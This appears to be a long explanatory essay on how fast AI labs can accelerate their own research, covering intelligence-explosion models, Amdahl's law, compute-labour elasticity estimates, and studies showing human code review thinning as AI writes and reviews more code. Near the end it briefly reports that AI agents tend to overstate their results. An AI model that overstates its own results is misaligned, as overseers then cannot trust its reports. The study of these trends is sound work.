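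If total research instead has to triple for each doubling of efficiency, the first doubling takes 20 months and the second takes 30, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Progress accelerates if total research has to less than double for each doubling of efficiency, and slows if it has to more than double.

Eth and Davidson compared how fast software efficiency and the number of researchers had grown, to find out which side of the line AI falls on. Epoch AI had estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The cost of running a model of a given standard had halved roughly every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months for both.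 They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which puts AI on the accelerating side.

Eth and Davidson name two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a lab can run at once, and training each new generation of model can take months. They answer that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so automated researchers could keep shortening both. The main dispute about the argument is how far this works, especially since the past gains came while labs were also buying many more chips. If it does work, Eth and Davidson think the first fully automated lab could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months.

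Davidson, a leading advocate of the argument, later gave about a 60% chance of software improvements packing more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* That leaves about a 40% chance of something slower. He gave only about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

This does not flatly contradict Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, because Naam was estimating the loop as it runs now, with people doing much of the work. Eth and Davidson describe a lab that needs no people for research, where the loop would be much stronger. An outsider can learn little from their conclusion about how fast Anthropic or OpenAI was moving in 2026.

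### The discount in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, often cited as the extreme fast forecast, allows for a great deal of friction. In its story, a company runs 200,000 copies of a system that can code better than any person. They are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders each working at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. But the company's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because the extra coders run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns. The company also keeps its human engineers, who are still better at judging which research is worth doing.

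The same caution applied to real labs in the spring of 2026. Todd reported that the AI Futures team, the group behind the scenario, shared an estimate that AI had multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 1.6. He reckoned this would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz thinks such estimates are now out of date, and reads METR's figure as several months ahead of the scenario's timetable.

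### Does anyone hold the frictionless picture?

None of these writers argues that automated research would run without delay. Eth and Davidson discuss limited chips and long training runs, and Anthropic says its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. Anthropic comes closest to that claim in the last of its three scenarios, where AI systems build their successors and the pace depends entirely on the supply of compute and how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms. People are still involved, mostly in oversight and checking. Anthropic considers this scenario possible but thinks a lab where people still choose the direction is more likely for now.

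The picture of AI research as frictionless appears mostly in passing remarks. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents in parallel could "in principle" compress months of human research into hours, but their own experiment suggests otherwise. A training run took up to two hours, and the agents did well partly by building on one another's results. If each round of learning from those results needed a full-length run, a thousand agents might get through only five or six rounds in ten hours, because adding agents would allow more experiments per round but would not make the rounds shorter.

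Mowshowitz makes a similar slip when he summarises METR's report as finding "no clear bottlenecks in the way". METR wrote that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks for the next twelve months, but that its view of them had changed several times during the study and it might be missing important ones. Elsewhere in the review, Mowshowitz says that progress could still hit bottlenecks. He also quotes a projection by Todd, who by then had moved a long way from his doubts of the spring. Todd extrapolates the rising share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads and finds near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. This assumes that the work humans still do will be no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over.

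## Whether more AI agents mean faster research when compute is limited

The work that agents don't do takes as long as before, which limits how much they can speed up a lab's research. The invented lab from the earlier example has a ten-week research cycle, in which staff write code for six weeks and the experiment runs for four. If agents made the coding ten times faster, it would take 0.6 weeks and the whole cycle 4.6, so the lab would complete cycles about 2.2 times as fast. Even if agents coded instantly, the experiment would still take four weeks, so the lab could complete cycles at most 2.5 times as fast.

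Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who was thinking about computers with many processors. Let p be the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the part that AI speeds up now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up, S, is the old time divided by the new:

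S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 10, S is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or 2.17. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 2.5 here, so making the agents faster soon adds little. Doubling s from 10 to 20 raises S only from 2.2 to 2.3, whereas keeping s at 10 and extending the agents' help from 60% of the time to 80% raises it to 3.6.

This is why multiplying the number of a lab's agents by their speed does not give its research speed. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but if that labour could speed up only 60% of the calendar time, research would go less than 2.5 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden avoid the mistake by treating compute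 for experiments as a separate input, which they hold constant.

An agent that thinks 30 times as fast finishes any chain of reasoning in a thirtieth of the time, but 30 agents at normal speed help only if they can divide the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the means of dividing, coordinating and combining work as a separate scarce input. A lab without good ways to do this can have more research labour than it can use. Wen and colleagues' agents, for instance, drifted towards similar ideas unless people gave them different starting points.

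Amdahl's law describes a single project in which each step always makes up the same share of the work. Real labs are more flexible, because a researcher can start another project while an experiment runs. Until the lab runs out of chips, it can finish more projects a year this way, even if each takes as long as before. Agents might also find an experiment that answers the same question with less compute. The gain then depends on how far thinking can replace compute.

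### Trading labour for compute

Economists have a standard formula for this, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, from people and agents together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. At a high elasticity, careful thought can replace most experiments. The elasticity also describes how labs respond to prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by about 5% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 20% at an elasticity of 2.

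Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, compute stays fixed and labour grows 30-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/30), about 1.9 times its original level. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to √(KL) and output grows 5.5-fold. At an elasticity of 2, it grows 10.5-fold. The table also includes two elasticities from the dispute described below, along with a smaller and a much larger increase in labour.

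| Elasticity | Output with 4 times the labour | With 30 times | With 900 times | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 30 | none |
| 2 | 2.3 | 10.5 | 240 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, adding labour alone cannot raise output past a ceiling. The elasticity makes little difference when labour has grown only fourfold, since output then lies between 1.6 and 2.3 times its old level, but it makes an enormous difference when labour has grown 900-fold. The dispute over its value therefore matters more for forecasts about fully automated labs than for judging how fast a lab moved in 2026, when even generous estimates of uplift were about fourfold.

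The result also depends on how much weight the formula gives to labour. With an elasticity of 1 and a weight of about 0.4 on labour, the formula reproduces both Redwood Research's and Todd's conversions of staff uplift into faster AI progress. That match may only mean that both used the same rule of thumb.

Agents also run on chips that the lab could have used for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If a lab had to take a quarter of its chips away from experiments to increase its labour 30-fold, output would rise to 1.5 times its original level instead of 1.9 at an elasticity of 0.5, and to 4.7 times instead of 5.5 at an elasticity of 1.

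### How far thought can replace experiments

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that compute is the limit. They think a runaway loop in software would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a hint that compute matters, but admit it is a weak one because it cannot show whether more research effort could have produced the same progress.

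Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used 0.7, which economists had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they say, any software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. They add that programming libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated much of research without causing explosive progress. They do not rule out that AI research is unusual and has an elasticity of 1 or more.

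Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff in AI labs themselves. They used 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and staff can readily replace each other. On this measure the elasticity was 2.58, well into the range where compute would not hold research back.

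However, labs may have bought all that compute because improving larger models required larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting compute in units of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to a lab's largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than computing became cheaper. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

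The two results differ because of an assumption about whether useful experiments must grow with the largest model, and there is too little data to test it. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their near-zero estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues instead cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training. An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

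The higher estimate, 2.58, is also sensitive to the method and data used. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. They describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but it would put a ceiling on output, unlike 2.58. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a margin of error that included 1.

Davidson had already replied to Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated that, with equal weights, the borrowed factory figure would mean that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about six times (or five, without his rounding). He finds any ceiling below ten implausible, because such researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, choose and design experiments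 better, stop failing ones early and make every piece of software more efficient, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable savings to make.

Davidson also repeats the point he made with Eth that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, at least on models of a given ability. He adds that the factory estimates measure the effect of employing more workers, typically within a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital. They do not cover workers becoming smarter or faster, or their numbers growing a thousandfold. He thinks the elasticity for AI research most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would barely slow the early stages of an acceleration but could well stop it later.

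One objection is that only near-frontier experiments count, and that greater efficiency does not allow more of them because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it has not.

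Josephson (2025) disputes Davidson's view in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He thinks Davidson overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown, because a leading lab's modest experiment may now use hundreds of advanced chips. Tests of this size may be large enough to reveal a good idea, so progress could continue without many frontier-sized runs but still depend on compute.

Josephson and his colleagues looked for evidence in the history of language models. They separated improvements that help at every size from those that help only in large models. The second group includes multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to relate words to one another. Researchers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint, and its value became clear only as models grew. The team then measured how much computing several improvements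 saved in training a reduced version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Three that help at every size together cut the computing needed to reach the same result by a factor of about 3.5, while multi-query attention saved nothing. Josephson estimates that the Transformer itself is worth a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

He concludes that improvements of the second kind account for nearly all past gains, perhaps 99%. That figure rests largely on the Transformer and its derivatives, and one invention is a poor basis for predicting the next few years. The tests used a single small model and left out post-training, where labs often run many experiments on smaller models. Chen and colleagues' agents worked in roughly that area, testing hundreds of ideas in half-hour runs.

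This suggests that elasticity varies with the type of work within a lab. It is probably higher for work such as choosing training data or tuning a finished model than for designing a new architecture. Davidson thinks labs will follow whichever route compute restricts least, which would raise their overall elasticity. But small experiments can mislead even where elasticity is higher, as Wen and colleagues found in their disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4.

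### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The dispute over compute bears on a larger one about the software-feedback argument that Eth and Davidson made for Forethought. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They break the loop into three links: research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, progress speeds up by itself.

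Assuming that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, the elasticity of efficiency to effort is 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Whether the cycle can sustain itself therefore depends on how much greater capability increases research effort. Each extra point on the index would have to raise it by at least 15%.

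Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how model scores relate to engineers' productivity, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If Anthropic's engineers later became four times as productive, as staff reported in a survey, productivity grew by about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, it would have had to grow more than ninefold. They also think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and that total research effort rises by less than staff productivity because labour is only one of its inputs.

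The 9% is an average, though, and they expect the true value to be rising. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first eight points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times. The later points would then have been worth about 15% each, at the threshold. A low average over the whole period is therefore compatible with a loop that has recently become much stronger.

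The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, based on a 2024 study. Their own table also lists a 2026 estimate of ten times a year, which covers more of the process of building a model. Using that estimate in the same calculation, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But research effort has probably been growing faster than they assume since labs began running so many agents, which would raise the threshold.

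Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that it already has more than half the necessary strength, but they distrust the uplift estimate they used. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists called their calibration very loose and a first draft. They had considered shortages of data, experiments and compute, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

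A later model, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute. Tadepalli argues that efficiency cannot make up for missing capability, because no number of first-year students would match one outstanding researcher. Capability without efficiency also fails, because a fixed stock of chips gets spread thinly over more and more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must more than double what both can contribute.

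He estimated capability growth from METR's time horizons and took efficiency growth from published estimates. Each doubling of research effort yielded about 3.45 doublings in capability but only 1.07 in efficiency, barely above the minimum of 1 needed for progress to accelerate by itself. The margins of error for both reach well below 1. When he repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, progress accelerated by itself in 49% of cases. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

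Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. He does not claim to settle the argument about experiments, and he states that he leaves out the chips needed to test the researchers' ideas. If Josephson is right about those chips, the 49% is too high.

To answer the separate question of how much faster a lab moves now, an outsider has to return to p and the elasticity.

### Two numbers that outsiders have to guess

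The human-pace picture assumes a low p, the share of the calendar that agents speed up. If p is 30%, because the rest of the time goes to choosing problems, judging results and waiting for experiments, even instant agents would make the lab only about 1.4 times as fast. A low elasticity leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that agents do most of the thinking but then have to wait for chips. The frictionless picture requires an elasticity of at least 1 and a p of almost 1, because leaving even 5% of the calendar untouched would limit the lab to 20 times its original speed.

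CSET's workshop report describes several futures that differ mainly in what happens to p. In the Amdahl's law model, AI automates certain activities and then stops, so p levels off and the remaining work sets the pace. In the explosion model, p keeps climbing because each improvement helps AI take over more of what is left. In the expanding-pie model, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, and each discovery pushes p back down.

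The two numbers also interact. In Tadepalli's model, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and the elasticity describes how far more of one kind of research task can make up for less of another. Suppose that AI can do 60% of the tasks and has unlimited compute. If the tasks could not make up for one another at all, research would go at most 2.5 times as fast, the limit given by Amdahl's law. At his chosen elasticity of 0.61, the limit is about ten times. Two outsiders could therefore agree on how much of a lab's work AI does and still differ fourfold on the lab's maximum speedup, because they assume different elasticities.

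Outsiders can easily supply both numbers from personal experience. A programmer whose tests finish in seconds on a laptop has rarely had to wait for compute, and may assume that labs rarely wait either. An academic who shares a few chips with a whole department may assume that labs often wait.

Published figures do little to correct such guesses. An automation share does not give p, which depends on how long each stage of a project takes. Data on how staff spend their time, one of the measures that Chan and colleagues want companies to track, would help, but a four-week training run that nobody needs to watch would barely appear in those data. Staff may also have to approve results before the next step can begin, and a count of working hours would not include that wait.

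The elasticity is even harder to estimate. Whitfill and Wu had to rely on headcounts that mixed researchers with other employees, wages partly taken from job advertisements, and guesses about which chips each company used. Their data end in 2024, before agents did much research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, and only uncertain estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think we would learn more from targeted experiments than from further work with such records. Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal experiment would give randomly chosen teams inside a lab extra labour or extra compute, but they expect it to be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice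 the staff, twice the compute or both.

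## Whether human review still sets the pace

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on and approve. Review catches mistakes and means that at least two people understand each change. Of the habits an outsider might carry over from human teams, review looks like the safest to assume, because people can read only so much code in a day.

AI labs have good reason to keep human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a flaw in research code can end up in a trained model, where it may go unnoticed and where fixing it means training again. People usually notice a fault on a website sooner.

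In June 2026 Anthropic reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck. After the eightfold rise in merged code, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would need the whole working day to read them with the same care. Unless Anthropic's engineers now do little else, they must be reading much of the code more quickly, leaving it to an AI reviewer or merging it unread.

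### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Suppose a team produces 100 changes a week and its reviewers can read 120. Agents then double the team's output to 200. If the team still reads everything as carefully as before, it can merge only 120 changes a week, and the queue grows by 80 a week. After ten weeks, 800 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait almost seven weeks for review. The team delivers only 1.2 times as much as before, so an outsider who heard that output had doubled would see hardly any more products, as the human-pace picture predicts.

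Few managers would let such a queue grow for long. The reviewers could instead spend 40% less time on each change and approve all 200. Delivered work would then double, unless the extra mistakes took up the time saved. The company would look faster from outside, but the mistakes might cause outages or faulty products months later.

The team could also have an AI system review the changes. If it clears 80% by itself and passes the doubtful 20% to people, reviewers see 40 changes a week. The team could then raise its output to 600 a week before reviewers reached their old limit of 120. To an outsider, this team would look much like the one with hurried reviewers, because both release more. They would differ in how many mistakes got through, which the outsider might never learn.

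### A company that doubled its merged code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, including when each developer started to use AI.

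Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, but AI probably accounts for only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates, although the researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

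The number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. At first a queue formed, and at the peak in 2025 the slowest tenth of merged requests took at least 66 hours from first commit (a saved change to the code) to merge. That figure then fell because fewer requests went to careful reviewers. Among requests that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at their peak and still took at least 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

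The share of requests that any person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began to let AI approve some changes without a person.

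The company therefore sped up by letting some changes skip human review. Changes that a person still read and commented on moved no faster than before AI. An outsider who assumed in April 2026 that a colleague looked at every change would have been wrong for a third of them, even though the firm does not build AI models.

The thinner review did little visible harm. The share of requests that undid earlier changes did not grow. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, as one would expect if the extra fixes reflected a busier pace rather than worse code. The share of requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as nearly flat.

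Merge and revert rates are weak tests of quality. A high merge rate means little once approval has become easier to get, and developers revert a change only when somebody notices the fault. He et al. say their measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The measures rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

### From code written to software released

After code is merged, more work remains before it is delivered. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and tracked the effects of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work under the developer's supervision, and agents that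 work unattended.

Developers who used all three made 180% more commits but published only 30% more releases (finished versions of a program). The release figure leaves out unattended agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without these agents, the rise in commits is about 140%, so the gap is a little smaller than the first two figures suggest.

The gain shrinks at nearly every step. Supervised agents alone raised lines changed by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues think this happens because people still have to do part of the work at the later steps. In their model, each step combines the previous step's output with human effort, and an agent's output is useless until somebody has reviewed it.

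One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort is 0.25. At that value, an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of a step that depends equally on both by only about 26%. That ceiling is much lower than any in the dispute over compute, and agents that write code faster would not raise it.

In the model, the ceiling disappears at any step where AI output no longer needs a human check, and the company that He and colleagues studied had started to move in that direction. The estimate of 0.25 describes how developers worked when Demirer and colleagues observed them, and it could become outdated if working habits change.

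Releases may also rise slowly for reasons other than review. A project that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule while putting more into each version, and a count of releases would miss the difference. Demirer and colleagues also discuss the possibility that agents write wordier code, which would inflate the gains at the early steps. Their data cover several generations of models, and among the first users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

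They then looked for the extra software in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps appeared more often in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet. A lab doesn't have trouble getting its research tools found, because the people who need them work in the same building.

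### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. For each merged pull request, they checked whether a person other than the author had reviewed it within eight weeks, and how many comments people had left per thousand lines.

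People consistently reviewed about 80% of requests with no sign of AI use. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for requests with traces of AI, but this gap vanished when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. The sharp fall was among 42 accounts that merge hundreds of requests a quarter, usually with the help of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' requests in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. The decline was much smaller in projects that were active throughout, so part of it probably comes from newer projects with looser review habits.

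The study's counts imply that the share of merged requests that people reviewed fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, so people were still reviewing most of the requests these projects merged.

Comments per thousand lines fell much further, to 46% of their early-2024 rate for requests without signs of AI and to 36% for those with them. Most of the fall comes from longer requests. By Bodkin and colleagues' figures, the average reviewed request with no sign of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Bodkin and colleagues take the fall in comments per thousand lines as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. Reviewers may be skimming, or the additional lines may be repetitive code that needs no comment.

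The division between AI and non-AI requests is also imprecise. The researchers could detect AI use only where a tool had left a trace, and by the second quarter of 2026 about 17% of requests had one. They call this figure a minimum, so the non-AI group must contain a good deal of AI-written code.

Other studies of open-source code give mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged agents' requests faster than people's on average, but requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. Agents' requests may merge faster because developers give agents narrower jobs.

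The extra comments do not necessarily contradict the evidence of thinner review, because they come from a comparison of agents with people over the same period, whereas Bodkin and colleagues compare two periods. A study by He and colleagues found both effects inside one company. AI-written requests drew about 9% more human comments than other requests by the same author in the same month and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge, even as the share of all requests with a human comment nearly halved.

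*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that projects merge AI-generated pull requests less often than human ones. In its own analysis of 40,214 requests, the submitter's characteristics most influenced whether a project accepted a request, for people and agents alike. An established member of a lab's staff would presumably have an easier time getting an agent's work accepted than a stranger who sends it to a volunteer.

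### How much of this applies to a frontier lab

Using these studies to judge Anthropic or OpenAI risks another kind of mirror-imaging, in which the observer assumes that a lab reviews code the way a business software firm or a group of volunteers does. This assumption could lead the observer to overestimate or underestimate the lab's pace.

The company studied by He and colleagues resembles a lab in some respects. Its staff had all the AI they wanted. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Most of Anthropic's code is new, since Anthropic dates from 2021. But staff at the company in the study were working towards a public target for pull requests, while Anthropic says it does not reward people for the amount of code they write.

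Remarks by lab staff suggest that some have moved further from human review than that company had. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff now have to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced, although people were still reading the code only a generation or so earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on its third step, where AI reviews the changes and people step in only for exceptions. These are informal comments by people who are unusually keen on the tools, and they don't show what share of the code people still read. But they describe practices that an outsider judging the labs by how ordinary firms work would not expect.

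Anthropic has confirmed that an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can enter the company's codebase. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. The checks in use at the time had missed all of those bugs, so the AI reviewer would have been a valuable addition. The test is weaker evidence on whether it could replace people, because it did not count the bugs that human reviewers had caught and the AI would have missed.

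One of Anthropic's examples hints at how much work a single human may now oversee. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, with one engineer overseeing it. To read every fix in a month, that engineer would have had to review about 36 each working day. Anthropic does not say how many of them a person read. It says the work would otherwise have taken someone four years, so using Claude would have saved a great deal of time even with slow, careful review.

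Stricter rules could make human understanding a limit on the pace of research again. Bodkin and colleagues want labs to admit independent auditors, who would pick pieces of research and ask the staff responsible to explain them without help from AI. If the staff could not, the lab would have to stop using the work until they could. Sampling would keep the burden small, because if staff failed to understand a quarter of a lab's projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. No lab has tried the scheme, but a lab that did would have a reason to produce no more research than its staff could explain.

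Some research work also needs less review than product work. A script that a researcher runs once may never enter the shared codebase, so nobody has to approve it. A tool for cleaning data is useful as soon as a colleague can run it, long before any release to customers. The 30% rise in releases understates the gain for this sort of work, because the lab can skip several of the steps at which the gain shrinks.

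The lab still has to decide whether a result is real, and pull request counts don't measure that work. Agents tend to overstate their results, as Owen and Bye documented, which makes this check slower. Anthropic also reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so someone has to spend time choosing among them.

In a lab, delivery therefore means something closer to a confirmed improvement in a model than to a merged change or a published program. The studies of other developers don't measure such improvements, but they show that the volume of code is a poor proxy for delivery. Demirer and colleagues found a 741% rise in lines of code with supervised agents, an 8.4-fold increase that almost matches Anthropic's. Among developers on GitHub, it came with 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Anthropic's researchers may well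 have got much more out of their eightfold increase, but the increase alone is compatible with a gain as small as that.

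## What staff estimates and usage figures can show

AI companies publish many figures about their own research, including merged code, staff estimates of how much more they get done with AI, and counts of the hours agents run and the tasks they finish. Most of these figures bear on automation share or uplift, and very few on acceleration, although some news reports present them as evidence of acceleration.

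### Staff estimates at Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much output with the model. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's definitions or their own biases.

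By October the estimates were far higher. During its study of the company, METR looked at informal polls on Slack. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the figure as "up to" 12 times, which would mean the average was lower.

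The rise from 4 to 12 in seven months comes from two polls that are hard to compare. The March figure is a median across research teams, while the October figure comes from users of the newest model, who may be keener than their colleagues. If the October average is a mean, a few very high answers could also have pulled it up. In a LessWrong forum post, wunan reports staff estimates from an earlier Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. Among heavy users, the median was 2 times and the mean was more than 3.

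METR called the Slack polls very weak evidence because, Infobae reports, staff answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain of the same size for the company. An Anthropic employee said that "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times faster than before. Someone with that experience might well answer "ten times" in a poll. But in the invented lab, coding ten times as fast made the whole research cycle only 2.2 times as fast.

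By the rule of thumb that a fourfold uplift makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, a 12-fold uplift would make it about 2.7 times as fast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about twice as fast, which by the same rule would take less than a sixfold uplift. This gap doesn't prove that staff exaggerated in October, because METR's benchmark data cover the whole preceding year, and for most of that year staff had weaker models and reported smaller gains.

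Redwood Research's post on the fourfold estimate proposes improving polls by asking the employees who have thought most about the question, even if the sample is then unrepresentative, and by correcting for low-value work that they would never have done without AI. METR (2026) surveyed technical staff in the spring and asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. It considers surveys flawed but useful, and thinks their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

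### When METR timed developers

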